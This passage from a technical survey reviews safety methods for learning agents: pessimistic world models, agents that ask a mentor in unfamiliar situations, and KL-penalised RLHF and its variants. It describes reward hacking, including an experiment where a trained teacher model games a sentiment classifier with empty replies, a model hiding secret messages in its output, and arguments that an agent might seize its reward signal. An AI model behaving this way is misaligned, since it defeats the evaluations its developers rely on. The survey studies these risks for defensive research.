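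A third approach replaces the long list of models with a single adversarial one. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes having an adversary train a world model to give the agent low rewards, provided the model still fits the data almost as well as the best model does. The agent then learns inside this model. For example, if lying has always led to punishment in the data, the adversary can choose a model in which even undetectable lies lead to punishment. RAMBO trains its simulator against the policy in much the same way, but offers no guarantee about unprecedented events.

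The adversary may find a plausible bad outcome for every action, and then the agent cannot act. *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests adding data that show some actions to be harmless, or limiting the pessimism to specific questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. With the second remedy, designers must again decide in advance what to worry about, which removes part of the original appeal.

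*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how far such guarantees still hold when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. The analysis covers tasks of limited length, so it does not apply directly to the golden handcuffs agent, but it does cover the decision to hand over when a value falls below a threshold. If the error in the predictor's probabilities for whole trajectories is at most $b$ under any policy the agent considers, the error in the estimated value can be as large as $(L+1)b$. To guarantee that the agent makes every handover the ideal agent would make, the designer has to raise the threshold by that amount. With $L = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.002$, the threshold rises from $-1$ to $1.002$, and the agent always hands over because no value can exceed 1.

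Errors are also hardest to limit in unusual situations. If a history has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the training data, Suwandi's bound on the prediction error from that point on can be 100 times as high as the bound for an average run. There is no bound for histories that could not occur in training, and the handover matters most in those situations.

An agent that hands over to its mentor at exactly the right moments can still fail where the ideal agent succeeds. Suwandi gives an example with two equally probable worlds and two actions, each of which succeeds in a different world and fails in the other. The ideal agent's rule for ties makes it take the first action. The learned agent takes the second because of a tiny error in its predictions. Neither calls the mentor, because both expect to succeed about half the time. As a result, the learned agent always fails in the world where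 the first action works, while the ideal agent always succeeds there.

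## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent can decide when to ask for help by measuring only how far its present situation is from those in which it has seen its mentor act. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell describe such an agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. It doesn't need to assign a probability to every possible world. If a porter has steered the hospital robot around a cart at a junction, the robot can manage alone when the cart stands slightly further left, but it calls the porter if smoke fills the corridor, because it hasn't seen the porter act in a situation like that.

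This works only if the mentor's action in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. Let $x$ be a situation, described by $n$ numbers, and $\pi^m(x)$ the mentor's action there. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ at step $t$ avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The *local generalization* assumption is that some number $L$ satisfies

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

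for all situations $x$ and $x'$. Both terms on the left are about the same situation $x$. The first is the mentor's action for it, and the second is an action borrowed from $x'$. Borrowing changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, the borrowed action adds at most 0.1 percentage points.

The agent needs the right distances, but it doesn't need to know $L$. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would violate the assumption, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart. The puddle in the corridor poses the same problem. The assumption can't be dropped, because without it one wrong action could mean certain catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, without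 the assumption, an agent that rarely asks can't be safe in every case, even if the mentor follows a simple rule.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

The chance of getting through $T$ steps without a catastrophe is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

because the agent has to survive every step. Each factor is the chance of surviving one step after surviving all the earlier ones, so the steps need not be independent.

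Most learning theory only requires the average error to shrink towards zero. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps, and each has a 1% chance of sending it down the staircase. Its error rate is 0.1%, but its chance of not having fallen is about 0.004%. If mistakes grow with the square root of the number of steps, the robot will have made 10,000 after 100 million steps. Its error rate will have dropped to 0.01%, but its chance of not having fallen will be about $10^{-44}$.

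Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore measure the agent's *regret* as

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

which is how much lower its chance of surviving all $T$ steps is than the mentor's would be in the same situations. They want this total, and not just its average per step, to approach zero for large $T$. The share of steps on which the agent asks should approach zero as well.

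### Many small risks

Local generalization alone does not make this possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if each situation is a single random number between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

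The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which, so asking the mentor in one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action's extra risk rises from zero at a section's edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle, the most that local generalization allows.

In a run with a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections get no query. The agent has to guess in those sections, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

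The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask in all of them. With a million sections, each risk would be so small that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### When the mentor follows a simple rule

In that proof, the mentor's action can change arbitrarily from one section to the next. The positive theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is limited in one of two ways:

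- It has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of two possible answers. In this case, the situations must also be partly random, so that no step's probability is concentrated too heavily on a few of them.
- It has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation after seeing the earlier answers. Here the situations may come in any order.

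The rule "enter the lift if the load is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit allows a heavy load and forbids a lighter one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, since an opponent can always pick a load between the heaviest known to be allowed and the lightest known to be forbidden.

If $d$ is the relevant dimension and $\sigma$ measures how spread out the random situations are, the expected regret under either condition is at most of the order

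$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T,$$

and the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. (When the situations can come in any order, $\sigma$ drops out.) Both the extra chance of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query therefore go to zero.

The later version by Plaut and colleagues has a simpler algorithm:

1. The agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each the same weight.
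2. In each new state, the policies vote on an action. The agent draws a proposal at random, in proportion to the weights behind each action.
3. It finds the nearest state in its log in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and logs the answer.
4. If the state is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.
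5. On a small random share of steps, it also asks the mentor in order to check its policies, and reduces the weight of those that would have acted differently.

The third step counts only examples of the proposed action. If the robot proposes to drive on, a nearby state in which the porter stopped does not make that action familiar.

The random checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits the extra risk of each one to $L\varepsilon$, so the total extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times $L\varepsilon$. For $n = 1$ and a million steps, the theoretical settings are $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and about 32,000 random checks. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this leaves about 32 mistakes, which add at most about 3.2 percentage points to the risk if $L = 1$. With more than two actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to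 predict whether the mentor would take it, and the bounds grow with the number of actions.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell give another algorithm for rules like the weight limit, with bounds that contain no hidden constants. The robot sorts loads, scaled from 0 to 1, into narrow bins. It asks the mentor the first time a load falls into a bin and repeats that answer for later loads in the same bin. The answer may be wrong for part of the bin that contains the real limit, so the robot splits a bin in half after a certain number of uses. The earlier answer then applies only to the half it came from, and the robot asks again when a load first falls into the other half. With $L = 1$ and about 32,000 initial bins, a million rides add at most 0.4% to the chance of catastrophe, and the robot asks the mentor at most 158,000 times, or on 16% of rides. For a billion rides, with more bins, the chance of catastrophe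 rises by at most 0.013% and the robot asks on at most 2.8% of rides. These bounds hold even if an opponent chooses the loads.

### High reward without resets

The agent must also deliver the hospital's parcels. Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that collect reward in a world where actions affect later states, some errors are permanent, and the agent is never reset to the start. The number of states may be infinite, so the agent may never see the same one twice.

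Regret now means the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when both start in the same state and act separately. If the mentor takes the lift in the "Heaven or Hell" problem and the agent falls down the staircase, the agent's regret grows every day from then on. Cohen and Hutter's comparison starts from whatever state their Bayesian agent has reached, so it would not count those losses.

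The algorithm stays the same. It never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor's actions, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses definitions based on the probabilities of reaching particular states. It also assumes local generalization for the effects of actions, meaning that an action borrowed from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's own choice.

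Each mistake can then shift the probabilities of later states only slightly. If $R$ is the bound on total extra risk, the agent loses at most about $TR$ by ending up in worse states than the mentor, and at most another $R$ by choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. Since $R$ is of the order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, the total loss is at most of the order

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d \log T + 1/\sigma).$$

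This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with both irreversible errors and infinitely many states. The guarantee is only that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor, so a robot whose mentor is a slow but careful porter may stay slow.

### The cost of dimension

The bound becomes weak when a state takes many numbers to describe. The table omits constants and logarithms, and applies when the agent can earn at most one point per step.

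| Numbers per state ($n$) | Bound on lost reward over a million steps | Steps until the bound falls to 1% of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 934,000 | $10^{404}$ |

The agent needs a logged example near every state it may visit. If examples are spaced 0.1 apart, it takes about 10 to cover a line of length 1, but about 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

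The bound on queries has the same exponent, so the middle column also applies to the number of times the agent asks, except that the query bound includes a factor of $D^n$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states visited. If $D = 2$ and $n = 10$, this factor is 1,024 and the bound far exceeds a million, so the agent could ask on every step without exceeding it. Measuring distance in larger units makes $D$ smaller but raises $L$ in proportion, which weakens the bound on lost reward.

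These are worst-case limits, and a real robot might need far less help. The exponent does not come from irreversible errors. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same one in 2012 for worlds where the agent can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting with an offline dataset, which could greatly reduce the number of queries. The porters' first year of trajectories would be a natural choice.

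Computation is a further obstacle. For a class with VC dimension 10 and a million steps, the list of policies could have up to about $10^{76}$ entries under the standard bound. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Fewer questions in smaller worlds

Two earlier methods have much better query bounds, but both assume a finite number of states. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls the mentor an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it must have at least some minimum chance of taking a best action.

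Kosoy's agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the agent's next action, the agent lets the advisor act instead. Otherwise it goes ahead, since anything the advisor might do is safe. The agent discards hypotheses that become very improbable so that they don't make it delegate forever, which leaves a small chance that it discards the true one.

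Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor. Even if porters rarely use a short, safe corridor, the agent can learn to take it every time, whereas Plaut's agent is guaranteed only to match its mentor.

With a planning horizon of a million steps, and ignoring other factors, Kosoy's bounds are about 32,000 points of lost reward and only 32 delegations. Both bounds contain a factor that grows as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, which pushes the bound on lost reward above the maximum possible reward.

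Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the learner request trial runs of a policy that it specifies. They prove that, for a large class of environments, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the number of steps in trial runs as $\log T$. At a million steps these are 1,000 and about 14, again ignoring constants. The algorithm also outperformed two standard exploration algorithms, R-Max and UCRL, in small grid worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both grow in proportion to $T$. The method also needs a way to carry out the trial runs, which for the hospital would probably be a simulator that models staircases accurately.

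### Do trained agents ask at the right moment?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler ways of asking for help in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and continue to the right-hand wall. The mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels.

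Asking for help always improved the results, but agents that asked when they were unsure of their next action mostly did so at the wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking just as often but at random worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked only as well as asking at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because some came early, when the mentor could still lead the agent to the coin.

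To find out what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first used the game's images. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and the agent and mentor together did better than the mentor alone. The second used only the original agent's internal features. It also did well, but it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, because the agent never had to look for the coin in training. A measure of familiarity based on those features would then miss the one change that matters.

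A larger comparison also found no reliable method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agent can hand control to an expert and take it back, and it receives a fixed penalty for each step the expert controls. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking with a fixed probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's confidence significantly outperformed a detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments. Controllers trained with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better than the ordinary methods, also in 10 environments, so the ordinary methods have a lot of room for improvement.

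These scores are averages over many attempts, and the agent starts over after each failure. Asking at random can therefore score well and still offer little protection against a rare catastrophe. A robot that asks on a random 10% of steps has a 90% chance of not asking at the step that takes it over the edge of a staircase.

### Mistaken, slow and absent mentors

A guarantee that the agent will match its mentor doesn't help much if the mentor is careless. A porter with a 99.9999% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a million steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to deploy the agent.

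The mentor in their model also always gives the same answer in the same situation. Two porters who prefer different corridors violate this assumption, unless the state records who is on duty. Kosoy allows the advisor's actions to vary but assumes that the advisor never takes an unsafe one. If a tired porter once drives the robot onto a weak ramp, the agent may take this as proof that the ramp is safe.

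All these models depend on help arriving before the agent has to act. A robot at a junction can usually wait, but a car that reaches an unfamiliar situation at high speed may be unable to wait safely. Answering can also take a lot of the mentor's time. At ten seconds per answer, a porter needs about 88 hours for 32,000 queries and almost 1,500 hours for 534,000. Danesh and colleagues warn that frequent requests can overburden people, and note that the real burden of a query varies with the circumstances, whereas their tests used a fixed penalty.

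For agents without a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful with food after food poisoning. Their model does not yet include this. It would help only when a milder bad experience comes before a catastrophe. A robot that skids on a wet floor can learn to slow down, but its first fall down a staircase may destroy it.

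## Language models held close to an imitation of people

Language models answer too many messages for a mentor to approve each one. Their developers instead start from an imitator, a model trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of the imitator to give more useful replies, and penalise the copy for moving too far from the original.

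The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Like other learned models, it overrates some replies, and training tends to push the policy toward them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's replies close to what people might write, where the reward model is more reliable.

### A price on unlikely text

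Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard objective and the policy that maximises it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the imitator and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

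If the imitator gives a reply a probability of zero, the best policy does too. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states the general rule that the divergence is infinite if the policy puts any probability outside the reference's support. In that respect the penalty resembles the constraints in BCQ and related methods. But language models give almost every text some small probability, so in practice the penalty discourages unlikely replies without ruling them out. A policy that always sends a reply to which the imitator gives probability $p$ has a divergence of $-\ln p$ nats, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and 13.8 for one in a million.

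A high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for departing from the imitator. Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot to answer patients' messages. The reward model scores a careful answer at 0.5 and an unfounded reassurance at 1, and the imitator gives the reassurance a probability of one in a million. When the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy sends the reassurance 0.015% of the time. This rises to 2.2% at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 95% at $\beta = 0.03$.

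*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that developers have almost always used the divergence above, and proposes alternatives that keep replies more varied. One of them, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, takes the divergence in the other direction. It averages over the imitator's replies and penalises the policy for dropping any of them. It would be a poor support constraint, because it stays finite when the policy adds something the imitator would never write.

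### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The hospital wants a chatbot that behaves like its staff, but it can only measure how closely the chatbot matches a model of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a close match to the model can be weak evidence that the chatbot behaves like the staff.

Suppose the staff never promise a patient a cure, and the imitator, which has seen a limited number of their messages, gives such a promise a probability of 1%. The imitator's prediction is nearly perfect, since the divergence from the staff to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A chatbot that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and promises a cure in 1 of every 100 replies. The chatbot's divergence from the staff is infinite, because they never make this promise. If its divergence from the imitator is allowed to reach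 0.14 nats, the chatbot can promise a cure in 10% of replies, and if the limit is 4.6 nats, it can do so every time.

The gap comes from how imitators learn. Training on human text minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$, which heavily penalises the imitator for ruling out something people do but barely penalises it for leaving a little probability on things people never do. Reinforcement learning then searches among those things for whatever earns a high reward.

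Cohen and colleagues still prefer the KL divergence to total variation distance, the alternative they examine. Limiting that distance to one percentage point would let the chatbot promise a cure 1% of the time, even if the imitator were perfect. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, which is what the designers were trying to prevent.

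### A switch that the data cannot rule out

More data would lower the 1% in this example, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it helps much less in new situations. They prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Its models include every computable way of predicting people, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior probability.

Suppose the staff have answered 300,000 messages. One program in the collection imitates them well. Another does the same until message one million, then does whatever earns the most reward. The two have made identical predictions so far, so the ratio of their probabilities has not changed since the start. If the switch takes 30 bits of extra code, the second program is about a billionth as probable as the first. When message one million arrives, a chatbot can adopt the second program's behaviour permanently with a total KL divergence of at most 30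 bits, or 21 nats, however many messages follow.

In general, let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, $U$ the function the agent maximises, and $v$ any value below the best achievable. Some policy then achieves more than $v$ with a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi).$$

$K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $\xi$ is the probability the Bayesian mixture gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. If $U$ just adds up rewards, $K(U)$ is tiny. The last term is harder to interpret. The bound doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen, or on how safe that behaviour was.

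The second program works like the rival model in the proof for Cohen and Hutter's 2020 pessimistic agent, where the rival made the agent cautious. But an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions, so the rival makes it assign some probability to behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

More data can make the simplest remaining novelty more complicated, but only very slowly. If the staff answer ten million messages, the data rule out a switch at message one million but not at message one hundred million, a number that takes hardly any more code to write. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait for such an event, and if it imitates perfectly until then, it has used none of its budget. As a practical parallel, they cite self-driving cars,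 which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem proves that some policy earns near-maximal reward while staying close to the imitation, but not that training will find this policy or that it is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base the claim of harm on separate arguments that an agent can best secure near-maximal reward by taking control of the reward signal. Limiting departure from the imitation to less than the theorem's bound might also exclude the policy, though nobody can calculate the bound for a real model.

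### The teacher who stopped replying

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train only the teacher, which was rewarded for each student reply according to how positive a small sentiment classifier scored it, from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The unmodified Mixtral served as the imitator.

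A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a strategy that earned enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning anything. The researchers therefore designed a policy network with a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward.

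With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then fell silent too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the budget. After that, silence was the obvious continuation of the transcript, so Mixtral predicted more of it and the teacher could stay silent while using almost no more of the budget. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more rewards. A 10-nat budget was too small to force silence, but the teachers with that budget used nearly all of it trying, with moderate success.

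A policy can stay within 10 nats of the imitator, Mixtral, while always doing something that Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers, even once in 22,000 conversations, repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, though they could not measure this.

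They then continued training with 512-token conversations and the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance in a long conversation, because the switch adds to the total divergence only once.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less training:

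| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20-nat policy | original, 88.7% to 11.3% | original, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Original model against 10-nat policy | original, 84.7% to 15.3% | original, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat, 85.7% to 14.3% |

The experiment supports the claim that optimising an imitator can produce simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. It did not test whether near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Silence was simple and probably optimal here, but Cohen and colleagues point out that its optimality was not the reason it was simple. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event that triggered a change of behaviour, and Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator. No run used a better imitator, so the results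 don't show how much a better one would reduce the problem.

In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the paper's result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image causes a classifier to badly mislabel it. The reader wondered whether penalizing unusual summaries of a conversation, as well as unusual tokens, would catch replies that look ordinary token by token.

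### Taking the lowest probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks its models of the person by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act.

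Suppose three credible models of the hospital's staff are equally probable:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Refer the patient to a nurse | 30% | 39% | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| Send nothing | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the averages, so an optimiser with a budget of 3.9 nats could make silence certain. The pessimistic imitator gives silence a probability of zero, so an optimiser can't choose it with any finite budget, but this imitator asks the staff 20% of the time.

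The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $\nu_\alpha$ be the pessimistic imitator and $\mu$ the true model of the people. If $\mu$ is among the credible models, then $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people, even in new situations. The true model remains credible forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is its prior probability. If that prior is one in a million, setting $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ makes this probability at least 99%.

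There may be no policy within the budget, because credible models can disagree so much that the lowest probabilities are all close to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser decline to act, and ideally it then asks a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's own probability of asking tends to zero. If $\theta_t$ is that probability at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then

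$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\mu)} + 12\right).$$

The bound can be very large. In the paper's toy example, the imitator replaces a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It has about half a million models of the agent, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. If every model starts with the same probability, the bound is about $10^{50}$. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, and no client quit.

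A toy world has a short list of possible travel agents that includes the true one, but there is no such list for models of human writing. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues called a tractable approximation an open question and said that no state-of-the-art language model used the idea. They thought an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but were reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data.

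Long replies are another difficulty. If the lowest probabilities add up to 99% at every token, the imitator has only a 13% chance of finishing a 200-token reply without asking for help. Finishing 98% of such replies without help requires a sum of about 99.99% at every token.

### Agreement among real models

A method that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed for a different purpose comes close to the same rule and runs on existing models. They wanted protection from a model that hides a secret message or a security flaw in its output, which inspection may be unable to detect. Their algorithm takes $k$ models and a number $s$ of them that it can assume to be safe, without knowing which:

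1. It picks a model at random and draws a complete output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest figures divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains.

With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, each output appears with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in the table of replies above. A single outlying model can then block every output, so a larger $s$ is often more practical. Kalai and colleagues prove, without having to define "unsafe", that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. If those models average one unsafe output in 10,000 and $R$ is 4, the limit is 4 in 10,000.

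Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm with three image sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would leak a number a third of the time. With $s = 2$, the algorithm leaked none over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy test, as they acknowledge, because the two sources without card numbers were the same model, and the third gave its own picture a probability of 100%, which made it conspicuous.

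Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, even if all of them are harmless, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. It is more promising for short or tightly specified answers. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires one credible model to represent the people accurately, whereas Kalai and colleagues' guarantee requires several models that rarely produce anything unsafe. Kalai and colleagues' algorithm also draws outputs from already trained models, so their experiments don't show what happens when reinforcement learning optimizes a policy subject to the limit.

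### Pessimism about the reward

Most recent work keeps the imitator unchanged and makes the reward more conservative. A common method trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree. The usual ways of combining their scores include taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a variance penalty from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that these are versions of the softened worst case from offline reinforcement learning, applied to uncertain rewards instead of uncertain dynamics.

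Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspicious reply at 1 and two score it at 0, for an average of 0.8. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exact formula for the softened worst case gives 0.08, but the variance version gives $-0.98$, far below any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single outliers. But five reward models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. Their work is theoretical, with no training experiments.

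As usual with ensembles, disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all ten models share, such as rewarding silence. Ensembles also require more computation in training or use, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a distance instead. It penalises replies whose internal features lie in directions where the model's earlier fine-tuning data varied little, much like fitting an ellipsoid around familiar situations.

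Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, but it can make the same mistake. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that ordinary DPO favours a reply that the data suggest is slightly better than another, even when its value is much more uncertain, and offers a pessimistic version that avoids this. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions, it doesn't require even rough knowledge of which policy produced the replies in the data.

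*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for a range of errors in the preference judgements. According to the paper, a range that is too narrow or centred in the wrong place can preserve or amplify undesirable preferences. Its experiments were small, with the policy choosing from a fixed list of replies.

### Weak penalties and missing ones

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some recent work drops the KL penalty in this setting because it seems too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The paper also shows that, in theory, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to answers that pass the check, with their relative probabilities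 unchanged.

Restricting a model to answers that pass a check is harmless only if the check is reliable. Suppose the original model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and once in 10,000 attempts it uses a trick that passes the check without solving the problem. The restricted model then uses the trick 99% of the time, even though its KL divergence from the original model is only 9.2 nats.

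*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training, which keeps a reasoning model closer to the reference, can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns online, if the hacking comes from unfamiliar outputs. The rewards in that study came from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, so larger ones might behave differently.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the penalty directly. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters to earn high ratings from a small judge model, and measured real quality with a much stronger judge. They tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. Reward hacking, as measured by the stronger judge, was similar in all five cases.

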